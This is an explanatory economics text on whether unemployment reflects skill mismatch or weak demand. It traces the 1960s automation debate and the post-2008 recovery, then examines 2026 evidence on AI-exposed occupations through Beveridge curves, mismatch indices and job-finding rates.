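Solow pointed out a weakness in the evidence on occupations and industries. The statistics classified unemployed people by their last job. A factory worker replaced by a machine might find a few weeks' work in a busy shop, lose it, and then count as an unemployed shop worker. The unemployment rate in wholesale and retail trade had risen a full percentage point more than predicted, as one would expect if this happened often.

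Killingsworth objected that Kalachek had tested a claim nobody had made, that mismatch suddenly increased in 1957. Killingsworth had described a slow change since the war. The objection is fair, because a prediction based on the years 1948 to 1957 treats any worsening in that period as normal. But Killingsworth's forecast that a shortage of graduates would soon halt an expansion did not depend on when the change had started.

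Killingsworth's argument about Black workers was better supported. Their unemployment rate was about 60 percent higher than the white rate in 1947 and 1948, and more than double it from the mid-1950s. The gap was widest among people with a middling amount of schooling, so a simple lack of schooling did not explain it. Killingsworth wanted the government to hire and train poor people, many of them in the big northern cities, as aides to teachers, social workers and other professionals. Although he is remembered for stressing skills, this was also a call for more jobs.

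Denmark had already been through something similar. In the mid-1950s its government expanded technical training and offered firms incentives to open factories in depressed rural areas, with little success. Around 1958 Denmark's trade position improved, which let the government loosen monetary policy. The number of insured workers without a job fell by four-fifths between 1957 and 1962. The government itself said that few of its structural reforms had begun to operate when the upswing started.

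### Why unemployment fell to 3.3 percent

Congress cut taxes early in 1964, when US unemployment was 5.4 percent. The rate fell to about 5 percent by the end of that year, 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 and 3.3 percent in early 1969.

The least educated gained most at first, as Heller's Council had forecast. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, shows that during 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of school or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among those with only a high school diploma, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. Few of the people who found work could have completed federal retraining, since only 58,000 people did so in 1964, equal to 1.5 percent of the average number unemployed.

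Many economists considered the matter settled. Killingsworth replied that they were crediting the tax cut with everything that happened after it. He estimated that by 1969 the Vietnam War had lowered measured unemployment by 0.9 points, because young men were drafted or enrolled in college. Government work programs lowered it by another 0.5 points, because they had grown and their participants were now counted as employed. Another change in definitions lowered it by 0.2 points. Together these explain 1.6 points of the 2.1-point drop. Without them, he argued, unemployment would have fallen only to about 4.9 percent, close to his original forecast.

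His adjustments differ as evidence about workers' skills. The work programs show that people could do useful work when someone offered it. But changing a definition creates no jobs, and drafting a young man does not show that an employer would have hired him.

Killingsworth also noted that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries, which is a good reason not to give the tax cut all the credit. But military orders are also spending, and they created jobs for blue-collar workers.

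He also found that fewer men with little schooling had jobs in 1969 than in 1965, despite the boom. This alone is weak evidence, because there were fewer such men to employ. The share of workers with eight years of school or less had already dropped from 38 to 23 percent between 1952 and 1965.

The period from early 1964 to the end of 1965 is a better test, because the large troop buildup in Vietnam began only in mid-1965. Unemployment fell by 1.3 points. The rate at the end of 1965 would have been about 4.6 percent even with the entire half point that Killingsworth attributed to work programs by 1969 added back, which is slightly lower than he expected. The figures on schooling are harder for him to explain, because he had doubted that extra spending would help the less skilled much more than the highly skilled.

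Martin's warning about inflation also deserves some credit. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965 and by more than 5 percent in 1969. Solow deliberately left inflation out of his definition, which counted unemployment as structural only if more spending failed to reduce it. By that standard, very little unemployment was structural. A central bank that also has to keep prices stable would have counted less of it as slack.

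### Who is unemployed, and how many

President Lyndon Johnson signed the law that created the commission in August 1964, when people were still worried about automation. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, according to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. Only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books. One of the two was Solow, so the report does not independently support his view.

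The Commission concluded that technology strongly influenced which people lost their jobs, and where. It also concluded that total demand for goods and services was the most important influence on how many people were unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed and how hard it was for newcomers to find work.

The Commission compared the labor market to a "shapeup", in which a foreman picks the day's dockworkers from a waiting crowd. This is the hiring queue of case A. The Commission added that a person can move back in the queue even if job requirements don't change. As more people finished high school, those who had not finished looked worse by comparison.

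The report also projected that output per hour would rise by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while average hours fell slightly. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising.

That calculation cannot identify the cause of unemployment, because output would also have grown too slowly if a shortage of engineers had been holding back production. The Commission's better evidence was that unemployment fell when the government encouraged spending.

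The Commission also did not think that spending would be enough. It proposed public jobs for people whom employers passed over, a guaranteed minimum income and more training. One of its calculations shows how unemployment could stay high among nonwhite workers even when the overall rate was low. If overall unemployment was 3 percent in 1975, but nonwhite workers still held the same share of jobs in each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate would be more than five times that of the labor force as a whole.

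### The dispute after 2008

Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, after the financial crisis. Employers then began advertising more jobs, but unemployment hardly fell. In an August 2010 speech, *Inside the FOMC*, Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded that firms had jobs but could not find suitable workers. He calculated that if vacancies and unemployment had kept their earlier relationship, the unemployment rate would have been about 6.5 percent instead of 9.5 percent. He said the Federal Reserve had no way to turn construction workers into manufacturing workers.

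Kocherlakota said that most of the existing unemployment was due to mismatch and that monetary policy could not readily cure it. But by his own figures, mismatch accounted for three percentage points, which was about a third of all unemployment, though more than half of the increase since 2007. His calculation also assumed that only mismatch could have changed the relation between vacancies and unemployment. In *Cyclical Unemployment, Structural Unemployment* (2013), Peter Diamond, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how workers and employers find each other, warned against inferring mismatch from a change in this relation, which can have other causes.

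Edward Lazear and James Spletzer looked directly for mismatch in *The United States Labor Market: Status Quo or a New Normal?* (2012). The collapse of home building had put many construction workers out of work, and a lasting mismatch would have kept them unemployed while other industries searched for staff. Lazear and Spletzer found that mismatch between job seekers and vacancies rose during the recession but then receded. Changes in the mix of industries and the makeup of the population did not explain the high unemployment either.

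In *The Labor Market Four Years Into the Crisis* (2012), Jesse Rothstein examined wages among other evidence. Employers who are short of a skill should bid up the pay of people who have it. He found little sign of this and attributed most of the problem to weak overall demand for labor. Weak pay is evidence against a widespread skills shortage, but it could result just as well from a fall in demand for human labor as from a spending shortfall.

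Kocherlakota changed his position before the recovery had gone far. In 2011 he voted against further efforts to stimulate the economy. In September 2012 he proposed that the Federal Reserve keep interest rates close to zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as the inflation outlook stayed under 2.25 percent. He had earlier thought that monetary policy could not readily reduce unemployment to that level.

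Unemployment kept falling, reaching about 3.5 percent in late 2019. The number of unemployed people dropped from about 15 million to fewer than 6 million, without any retraining program on a comparable scale. Inflation stayed near or below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target for most of the decade. In 2012, most Fed officials expected unemployment to settle between 5.2 and 6 percent in the long run. By December 2019, their median estimate was 4.1 percent.

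Unemployment fell not only because people gave up looking for work, since the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job also recovered. That share fell from about 80 percent before the recession to 75 percent, and was back at about 80 percent by the end of 2019. The measure includes people without jobs whether or not they are looking for one, and its age range leaves out most students and retired people.

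Hiring software had meanwhile made some people's prospects worse. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) describe in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* how some employers programmed it to reject anyone who had been out of work for more than six months. Both work at the Economic Policy Institute, which favors stronger unions and low unemployment. They argue that banning the filter would only have changed who got hired, because weak spending had left too few openings. As the job market recovered, long-term unemployment fell even faster than overall unemployment.

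### How far the evidence goes

The 2010s are the better test, since there was no draft and inflation stayed low. Together, the two recoveries are strong evidence against a large, fixed skill gap. If several million people had been unable to do any job employers wanted done, more spending would not have brought unemployment so low.

They are weaker evidence against a skill gap that closes as the economy recovers. When applicants are scarce, employers train people, drop requirements they added when applicants were plentiful, and recruit in places they used to ignore. A laid-off builder might have learned factory work in 2014 because a factory was short of staff. He did lack that skill in 2010, and more spending helped him by giving the factory a reason to teach him. The recovery also took ten years, long enough for many older workers to retire and for better-educated young people to replace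 them.

Low unemployment can also hide a loss of valuable skills. Solow noted that when demand for some kinds of work falls, the people who do it may end up in badly paid jobs instead of becoming unemployed, which he did not consider much of an improvement. A machinist who becomes a night watchman is not counted as unemployed, although retraining might have helped him a great deal.

Both recoveries are also evidence against a large fall in demand for human labor. Some writers in the 1960s believed that machines would soon produce more than people could consume. Solow replied that output per hour was growing only slightly faster than before the war and that people showed no sign of losing interest in buying things. Robots and self-driving cars revived the fear in the 2010s, while employers were adding millions of jobs.

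### What could be different about AI

In both recoveries, firms that wanted to produce much more had to hire people, even with the help of machines, because someone had to drive the additional trucks and answer the additional telephone calls. If AI can do the additional work, sales could recover without much hiring. The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and it assumed that people would do the remaining work. Neither recovery tested that assumption, because no machine of the time could move from task to task as AI may be able to.

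AI may also affect different people from those Killingsworth worried about, who had little schooling. The country responded mainly with more schooling, and the share of workers who had finished high school rose from 43 to 58 percent between 1952 and 1965. AI can do many tasks that people learn in college, so a few more years of education may not lead to safer work. Extra spending might still create plenty of jobs in construction or care, but a laid-off accountant who took one could lose much of their pay.

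AI may also spread faster than earlier technologies did. Studies for the Commission suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Firms can adopt AI faster because much of it runs on computers they already have or can rent. Unemployment took about five years to reach its low in the 1960s, and ten years to do so after 2009. That would be a long wait if many people lost their jobs within a year or two.

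Rapid adoption of a new technology does not have to raise unemployment, though. Bivens and Zipperer point out that productivity growth rose sharply in the late 1990s, as businesses adopted the internet, while unemployment fell and most workers' pay rose. They take this as a reason to worry less about AI than about economic policy. The late 1990s are weaker evidence about a technology that could also do the new jobs.

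Policymakers in 2026 are also less able to test for a shortage of demand by adding spending and watching whether people find work. Their predecessors could do this in 1963 and 2010 because unemployment was high and inflation was low. In 2026, unemployment is already low and prices are rising faster than pay, so a large stimulus could raise inflation even if AI were causing much of the difficulty in finding work.

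## What vacancy and unemployment counts show

When economists can't test for a shortage of demand by adding spending, they can compare the number of vacancies with the number of people out of work. This comparison is fairly good at distinguishing a skill mismatch, in which both numbers are high, from a shortage of jobs, but it can't show whether weak spending or AI caused the shortage.

### The Beveridge curve

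The *Beveridge curve* is the relation between the vacancy rate and the unemployment rate. It slopes downward because employers post many jobs in a boom, when few people are out of work, and few jobs in a slump. Economists usually read a movement along the curve as a change in demand for labor, and an outward shift, meaning more unemployment at the same vacancy rate, as a sign of mismatch between workers and jobs.

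The curve follows from how many people enter and leave unemployment. Economists often describe hiring with a *matching function*:

hires = Φ × vacancies^α × unemployed^(1−α)

Here Φ is *matching efficiency*, or how readily a given number of job seekers and vacancies turn into hires. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly hires respond to vacancies. If α is 0.5, doubling vacancies raises hires by 41 percent.

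Suppose α is 0.5, Φ is 0.3, and 1.25 percent of workers become unemployed each month. If vacancies equal 4 percent of the labor force, unemployment settles at 4 percent, the rate at which as many people find jobs as lose them. If employers cut vacancies to 2 percent, unemployment rises to 7.4 percent, which is a movement along the curve. If vacancies stay at 4 percent but matching efficiency, Φ, falls by a fifth, unemployment rises to 6 percent and the curve shifts outward.

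Unemployment would also rise to 6 percent if matching worked as well as before but a quarter more people lost their jobs each month. An outward shift therefore doesn't prove that people lack the right skills. Matching efficiency can also fall because job seekers search less or employers become choosier and take longer to decide.

The US Beveridge curve moved outward between 2009 and 2012. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that unemployment was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than the old curve would have predicted from the vacancy rate. Kocherlakota had inferred widespread mismatch from a gap of this kind, but most of the unemployment disappeared in the recovery.

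A movement along the curve can mislead too. If AI reads insurance claims, insurers advertise fewer clerks' jobs and more clerks are unemployed, just as if customers had stopped buying insurance. Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, note that mismatch unemployment caused by a shift between industries could also lower total demand, so that vacancies rise by less than unemployment. They argue that the unemployment added by this fall in demand should not count toward the natural rate, because more spending could cure it.

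### Do shifts between industries cause unemployment?

In 1982 the economist David Lilien argued that at least half of the ups and downs in US unemployment since the Second World War came from shifts in demand between industries. On his account, people who lose jobs in shrinking industries need time to find work in growing ones. If he was right, policies to raise total spending would do little to reduce unemployment.

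Lilien measured these shifts by how much employment growth differed between industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Measuring labor market* gives his formula:

σ = √[Σ Sᵢ(gᵢ − g)²]

Sᵢ is an industry's share of employment, gᵢ is its employment growth over the year, and g is the growth of total employment. If two equally large industries both grow by 2 percent, σ is zero. If one grows by 4 percent and the other doesn't grow, total employment still grows by 2 percent, but σ is 2 percent. In annual data from 1948 to 1980, Lilien found that unemployment tended to be high when σ was high.

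Abraham and Katz showed that an ordinary recession would produce the same pattern. Service employment grew quickly in those decades and reacted little to the business cycle, while manufacturing employment grew slowly and reacted strongly. For example, if the two sectors are equally large, and services normally grow by 3 percent a year and manufacturing by 1 percent, σ is 1 percent. If a recession lowers service growth by one point and manufacturing growth by three, services grow by 2 percent, manufacturing shrinks by 2 percent, and σ doubles. No spending has shifted permanently from goods to services, and manufacturing recovers when total demand does.

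The same thing can happen if laying people off costs firms less than hiring them. Then the industries that react most strongly shrink quickly in a recession and grow back slowly, which makes σ larger in bad years.

Abraham and Katz used vacancies to decide between the two explanations. If demand had merely moved from one industry to another, the growing industry would have unfilled jobs, and vacancies would rise along with σ. If total demand had fallen, vacancies would fall. The United States did not yet collect comprehensive vacancy data, so they used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 newspapers, divided by the number of jobs.

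Abraham and Katz estimated that, from 1949 to 1980, a one-standard-deviation increase in σ went with unemployment about 0.7 percentage points higher and job advertising about 9 percent lower in the same year. British data for 1961 to 1981, which included actual vacancies, gave a similar result. Abraham and Katz concluded that swings in unemployment came mainly from changes in total demand.

Their test is less informative about AI. It distinguishes a fall in total demand from a shift between industries, in which some need more workers and others need correspondingly fewer. AI could reduce employers' need for clerks without increasing their need for anyone else. Employment growth would then differ more between industries, unemployment would rise and vacancies would fall. These changes would look like a fall in total demand on the test, even if spending had not fallen.

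Moves between industries account for some unemployment even in good years. Brainard and Cutler (1990), in *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, used a different measure and attributed about 40 percent of unemployment on average to such moves, and a larger share of long-term unemployment, but the business cycle explained much of the year-to-year change. *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor* (2016) describes ample evidence that people who change industry are out of work for longer, but finds it less clear that bigger shocks between industries raise the share of unemployment that such moves explain.

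### Counting the hires lost to mismatch

Şahin and colleagues measured mismatch by estimating how many more people would find work if job seekers were looking in the right places. They built on Richard Jackman and Stephen Roper (1987), who showed that total hires are highest when every part of the labor market has the same number of vacancies per job seeker.

If the same matching function holds in each occupation, one more job seeker in occupation i adds (1−α)Φ(vᵢ/uᵢ)^α hires, where vᵢ is the number of vacancies there and uᵢ the number of unemployed people. An extra job seeker therefore adds more hires where there are more vacancies per unemployed person. Moving people from crowded occupations to less crowded ones raises total hires until vᵢ/uᵢ is the same in every occupation, when they equal Φv^αu^(1−α), where v and u are the totals for the economy.

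Actual hires are the sum of Φvᵢ^αuᵢ^(1−α) over all occupations. The mismatch index, M, is the share of possible hires that the economy loses, or 1 minus actual hires divided by the maximum. Φ cancels out, which leaves:

M = 1 − Σ (vᵢ/v)^α (uᵢ/u)^(1−α)

The table works through an example with two occupations, α = 0.5 and Φ = 0.3.

| | Occupation A | Occupation B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
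| Vacancies | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Hires per month | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.0 |
| Unemployed, if spread in line with vacancies | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Hires per month in that case | 4.2 | 17.0 | 21.2 |

Each occupation contributes √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 to the sum, so M is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Mismatch prevents a fifth of the economy's possible hires. For those hires to happen, 60 of the 100 job seekers would have to move from A to B.

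Suppose employers now withdraw half the vacancies in each occupation. Hires fall by 29 percent, from 17 to 12 a month, but M is still 0.2, because each occupation's share of vacancies is unchanged. This is useful because a general shortage of jobs isn't mistaken for a mismatch, but it also means M doesn't measure how serious the shortage is. Moving 60 people would now add three hires a month, whereas restoring the lost vacancies would add five.

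Şahin and colleagues got from hires to unemployment by calculating, month by month, what the unemployment rate would have been if the misplaced job seekers had been in the right occupations. With M at 0.2, people would find jobs 25 percent faster at first. As unemployment fell, fewer people would compete for each vacancy, and those still looking would find work even faster. *Mismatch unemployment* is the gap between the actual unemployment rate and this lower calculated rate.

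### Mismatch in the Great Recession

US unemployment rose by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.6 percent in 2006 to 10 percent in October 2009. Şahin and colleagues calculated how much of this rise came from worsening mismatch, dividing the labor market in several ways. Their lower figures allow for differences in productivity, matching efficiency and job loss between industries or occupations.

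| Mismatch between | Contribution to the rise (points) | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 17 industries | 0.6 to 0.75 | 11 to 14% |
| 21 broad occupations | 0.6 to 1.15 | 11 to 21% |
| Narrower occupations | 0.9 to 1.6 | 17 to 29% |
| Counties | 0.1 | 3% |

Mismatch can also lead firms to create jobs in the wrong places, since vacancies are easiest to fill where too many people are looking for work. Allowing for this raised the estimated effect of mismatch on the unemployment rate by at most half a percentage point. Şahin and colleagues concluded that mismatch explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment.

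They call this an upper bound because they assume people can move between occupations instantly and at no cost, so a laid-off bricklayer could become a nurse as soon as a hospital has a vacancy. Training a nurse takes years, so some of that mismatch would remain under any realistic policy.

But the calculation also misses mismatch within an occupation. If a county has many vacancies for web developers and many unemployed web developers, they count as well matched, even if the job seekers know only outdated software. Using finer categories can only raise M, as the table's two rows for occupations illustrate, but the household survey was too small for Şahin and colleagues to divide occupations further. This matters for AI, which may change the skills an occupation needs before it changes how many people work in it.

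Mismatch also explained a larger share of the rise in unemployment among more educated people, from about 12 percent for those without a high school diploma to 24 percent for college graduates. A degree can train people for a narrow specialty, though it can also make them more adaptable.

Most of the rise in mismatch was temporary. Across industries, M rose from 2 or 3 percent in 2006 to 7 or 8 percent in mid-2009, and was almost back to its old level by 2011. Construction and manufacturing accounted for just over half of the job losses, so the slump itself left many people looking for work in industries with few openings. More spending could therefore have reduced part of even the third of the rise in unemployment that Şahin and colleagues attribute to mismatch.

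In 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Elsie Peng and Ronnie Walker calculated a related index, the share of job seekers who would have to change occupation to make vacancies per job seeker equal in every occupation. In the example above, it would be 60 percent. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the index had fallen since 2022 and was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. This is evidence against a large new mismatch between occupations, but not against one within them.

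### Vacancies and job seekers by AI exposure

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo looked for signs of AI in the same kinds of data. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a person could do in half the time, without loss of quality, using a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and related software. They scored each industry's adoption of AI by the share of its online job ads in which employers ask for AI or machine learning skills. They divided workers into four groups, by whether their occupation's exposure and their industry's adoption were above or below average.

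| Exposure / adoption | Examples | Share of labor force | Job-finding rate, 2012–26 average | Change in unemployment rate, end of 2022 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Software developers, lawyers, accountants | 24% | 22.9% | Just under 1 point |
| High / low | Hospital nurses, construction managers | 27% | 26.4% | About 0.5 points |
| Low / high | Car assemblers, power-line installers | 6% | 25.3% | Slightly down |
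| Low / low | Schoolteachers, cooks, construction laborers | 43% | 28.5% | 0.4 points |

The unemployment rate rose most, by 1.4 percentage points, among people in the most exposed occupations, where AI could speed up at least three-quarters of the tasks. These people make up only 4 percent of the labor force. In both breakdowns, unemployment rose mainly because hiring slowed, and layoffs contributed little.

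Labor market tightness has largely returned to its pre-pandemic level for workers less exposed to AI, but since 2023 it has stayed below that level for highly exposed workers, especially in industries that have adopted AI. The result holds whether exposure is measured by OpenAI's ratings of tasks or by records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

Ahn and Carollo take this as a sign that employers are creating fewer jobs for exposed workers. Firms may be reorganizing tasks or using AI in place of some people. They may also be postponing hiring until they know more about the economy and what AI can do.

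A growing skill mismatch is harder to see in these numbers. Highly exposed workers still have more vacancies per unemployed person than other workers do, as they did before the pandemic, but the gap has narrowed. Other things equal, a narrower gap would lower M, which may help explain why Goldman Sachs's index has not risen. A laid-off accountant now has fewer accounting jobs to apply for, but the number of vacancies elsewhere that accountants can't fill is not growing.

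Pay and hours also point to weaker demand. Workers in AI-exposed occupations and AI-adopting industries used to get faster raises than others, even after Ahn and Carollo controlled for education and labor market tightness. That advantage shrank after 2022 but did not disappear. Exposed workers also still work longer hours than others, but by a smaller margin. Meanwhile, more people in the most exposed occupations reported that their duties had changed while they stayed with the same employer.

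### Unequal chances of finding work

Ahn and Carollo next estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding a job within a month, based on AI exposure, AI adoption, age, sex, education and tightness in the person's occupation. On average, people in the high-exposure, high-adoption group were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work than similar people in the group low on both.

Ahn and Carollo then measured how much these estimated chances varied among the unemployed. The variation was roughly constant until 2023 and then grew. AI exposure and adoption added 0.8 percentage points to the standard deviation after November 2022. Without the AI scores, the variation hardly changed over time. Workers' chances of losing a job did not become noticeably more unequal.

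The design of the calculation partly explains why AI accounts for so much of the increase. Ahn and Carollo estimated the effect of each factor once, from data for 2023 to 2026, and applied it to every month. Their index therefore holds the effect of a given level of AI adoption constant, while adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. If more job advertisements in an industry mention AI, the index lowers the estimated chances of finding work for unemployed people from that industry, whether or not they are having more trouble. This problem does not affect their simpler finding that the share of unemployed people who actually found jobs fell most in the group with high exposure and high adoption.

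### Has AI raised the natural rate of unemployment?

Ahn and Carollo used two methods to estimate how far AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment.

Their model starts from Jackman and Roper's definition of structural unemployment as the number of job seekers who would have to move to make tightness equal everywhere. Ahn and Carollo rewrote this in terms of people's chances of finding work:

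change in structural unemployment ≈ u / (α × f × √(2π)) × change in the standard deviation of those chances

The calculation uses an unemployment rate, u, of 4 percent and a job-finding rate, f, of 30 percent. The 0.8-point increase in the standard deviation then raises structural unemployment by 0.14 points if α is 0.3, the paper's preferred value, and by 0.09 points if α is 0.5.

This formula depends on the assumption that matching works equally well in every part of the labor market, so that people find jobs faster wherever there are more vacancies per job seeker. The paper's own data contradict this. Highly exposed workers have more vacancies per person but take longer to find jobs, probably because skilled positions take longer to fill. When employers cut back on hiring these workers, the formula gives a higher figure for mismatch, even though vacancies per job seeker have become more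 equal across groups. The estimate of roughly 0.1 to 0.15 points may therefore measure weaker demand for exposed workers at least as much as mismatch.

Their other method uses trends and does not need this assumption. For each of the four groups, Ahn and Carollo separated the monthly rates of losing and finding jobs into a slow trend, a business cycle of about three years and random noise. They left out March 2020 to December 2021 because of the pandemic. The natural rate for each group is then the rate at which unemployment would settle if only the trends mattered:

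natural rate = trend job-loss rate / (trend job-loss rate + trend job-finding rate)

For example, if 0.7 percent of a group's workers lost their jobs each month and 22.9 percent of its unemployed found work, its unemployment rate would settle at 3.0 percent. If the job-finding rate then fell by 3 percentage points, the unemployment rate would settle at 3.4 percent.

The natural rate, estimated this way, rose by about 0.2 percentage points between December 2022 and mid-2026. Workers with high exposure and high adoption contributed about 0.12 points, and those with high exposure and low adoption about 0.05. Workers with low exposure and low adoption contributed another 0.05, which Ahn and Carollo think may reflect immigration or supply disruptions instead of AI.

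An increase of 0.2 points is roughly 340,000 people. The unemployment rate rose by 0.7 points over about the same period. Ahn and Carollo stress that their estimates are very uncertain, with wide ranges for each group, and say the results point to a risk that the natural rate has risen.

Calling this the natural rate also assumes that a slow change is not a shortage of demand. The method treats any weakness that lasts much longer than a normal cycle as part of the trend, whether it comes from cautious hiring, weak spending or a fall in demand for human labor. A central bank that accepted the higher figure might underestimate slack and tolerate more unemployment than it needed to.

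Other calculations also suggest a small effect. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that if the whole fall in employment among young, highly exposed workers had shown up as unemployment, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. Results also depend on how workers are grouped. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, used a different exposure score and found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute about half of the slowdown in job-finding to less exposed workers.

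There were also signs of recovery in the first half of 2026, when tightness, job-finding and moves between employers all increased among workers with high exposure and high adoption. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about AI. If the recovery continues, part of the apparent rise in the natural rate reflected a temporary pause in hiring. Neither retraining nor AI replacing workers would explain such a quick turnaround very well.

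### How reliable are vacancy counts?

All of these results depend on the number of open jobs in each occupation, which no official US survey measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many vacancies they have but publishes the answers by industry. Ahn and Carollo divided each industry's vacancies among occupations in proportion to online job advertisements collected by Lightcast, a data company.

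This method works only if employers advertise the same share of vacancies online for each occupation. Suppose an industry has 50 vacancies for programmers and 50 for cleaners, and advertises all of the programming jobs online but only half of the cleaning jobs. The method would then assign 67 vacancies to programmers and 33 to cleaners. A constant error would distort comparisons between occupations but not changes over time. But if employers started advertising more of the cleaning jobs online, demand for programmers would seem to fall.

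Counts of job advertisements can misstate vacancies because the share that employers advertise varies by occupation and over time. Abraham and Katz cite a 1965 comparison from Rochester, New York, in which employers were less likely to advertise blue-collar vacancies than white-collar ones. Şahin and colleagues had a similar difficulty with online advertisements, which overtook the official vacancy count in 2008 as more recruiting moved online. They adjusted for this and got nearly the same results.

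Researchers also have to assign job seekers to occupations. Şahin and colleagues assumed at first that people look for the same kind of job they had before. Ahn and Carollo divided the unemployed according to the occupations in which unemployed people had found work over the previous year. If laid-off programmers take jobs in shops, this method counts more of the unemployed as looking for shop work, which makes the market for programmers look better than it is. But Ahn and Carollo got essentially the same tightness when they used people's previous occupations.

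Employers advertise some jobs that they have no firm plan to fill, perhaps to collect résumés for later or to look as if they are growing. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells labor market data, reports that postings per hire had risen by 264 percent in a year. Employers may be advertising more jobs they do not mean to fill, posting the same job in more places, or hiring fewer people from each round of applications.

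Empty postings affect M and the Beveridge curve differently. If they are equally common in all occupations, M does not change, for the same reason that halving all vacancies left it at 0.2. But a Beveridge curve drawn from postings would shift outward and falsely indicate a mismatch. If empty postings are concentrated in one occupation, M is wrong too. In the earlier example, if employers did not intend to fill half of the 40 vacancies in occupation B, the true value of M would be 0.12. The official survey is less affected because it counts only jobs for which employers are actively recruiting.

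Even an employer with a real vacancy may not be struggling to fill it. Şahin and colleagues note that vacancies in the official data typically last two to four weeks, which suggests that most are part of ordinary recruiting. A high vacancy count alone is therefore poor evidence of a skills shortage.

AI also makes job advertisements easier to write, so their number can grow without any change in hiring plans. Some advertisements now carry a notice that the employer may use AI to screen applicants, and Ahn and Carollo acknowledge that these may appear in the data as jobs requiring AI skills. An industry that has only changed how it recruits could then appear to have adopted AI in its work.

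Work that AI creates inside a firm may never lead to a vacancy. If an insurer moves a claims clerk to checking the AI's decisions, the clerk keeps a job and no vacancy appears in the official survey. Changes in duties have increased among the most exposed workers, which suggests that such moves are becoming more common. If so, low vacancy counts in exposed occupations exaggerate how far demand for those workers has fallen.

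## What movements in and out of unemployment show

Economists can avoid some of the problems with vacancy counts by tracking people instead of jobs. Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, return to the same households in successive months, so researchers can see who lost a job, who found one and who stopped looking. These records show fairly clearly that US unemployment rose after 2022 because unemployed people took longer to find work, not because more people lost their jobs. They provide much weaker evidence about why hiring slowed.

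### Two ways for unemployment to rise

Suppose that each month a share s of employed people lose their jobs and a share f of unemployed people find one. If the unemployment rate is u, then s(1 − u) of the labor force become unemployed and fu find work. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal, which gives the formula that Ahn and Carollo applied to trend rates:

u = s / (s + f)

The job-finding rate fell from 30 percent in January 2023 to 25 percent in January 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). If 1.25 percent of workers lose their jobs each month, that drop alone raises unemployment from 4.0 to 4.8 percent. If job loss had instead risen to 1.5 percent a month, the effect would have been the same.

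| | Starting point | Slower job-finding | More job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers losing their jobs each month | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.5% |
| Unemployed people finding work each month | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Average time to find a job | 3.3 months | 4 months | 3.3 months |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for at least six months | 12% | 18% | 12% |

In recessions, layoffs usually jump first and soon subside, while job-finding slows later and takes longer to recover, as Macaluso explained in the Richmond Fed interview *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026). This time layoffs did not jump.

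AI can still be reducing the number of jobs, as in Fofanah's simulation. Suppose 15 of an insurer's 100 claims clerks quit or retire each year, and the insurer replaces only five of them because it now has AI to read claims. After a year, it employs ten fewer clerks and has laid nobody off. The ten applicants it would otherwise have hired lose out, and they have no way of knowing that AI was the reason.

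Slow hiring also makes any later wave of layoffs more harmful, as Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) pointed out. In the example above, if job loss rose by half, unemployment would reach 5.9 percent with a job-finding rate of 30 percent, but 7.0 percent with one of 25 percent.

### Longer searches

The number of unemployed people can be a misleading guide to how easily they find work. The number of Americans drawing unemployment benefits fell by 149,000 between August 2025 and June 2026. *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us* (Macaluso, 2026) attributes 142,000 of that decline to fewer new claims. People already on benefits were not leaving any faster. In the first half of 2026, 11.7 percent of recipients left each week, down from 15.2 percent in 2022.

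Some of those who left had not found work. People who had used up their benefits made up 3.3 percent of departures in 2022 and 7.3 percent in the year to June 2026. These figures leave out most unemployed people, because no more than about a third draw benefits.

The household survey also includes people whose benefits have run out. In February 2023, 17.8 percent of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, according to Gigafact's *Has long-term unemployment increased between May 2025 and 2026 in the US?* (2026). The share was 20.4 percent in May 2025 and 27.5 percent in May 2026. It fell to 25.5 percent in July, according to O'Trakoun's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* (2026).

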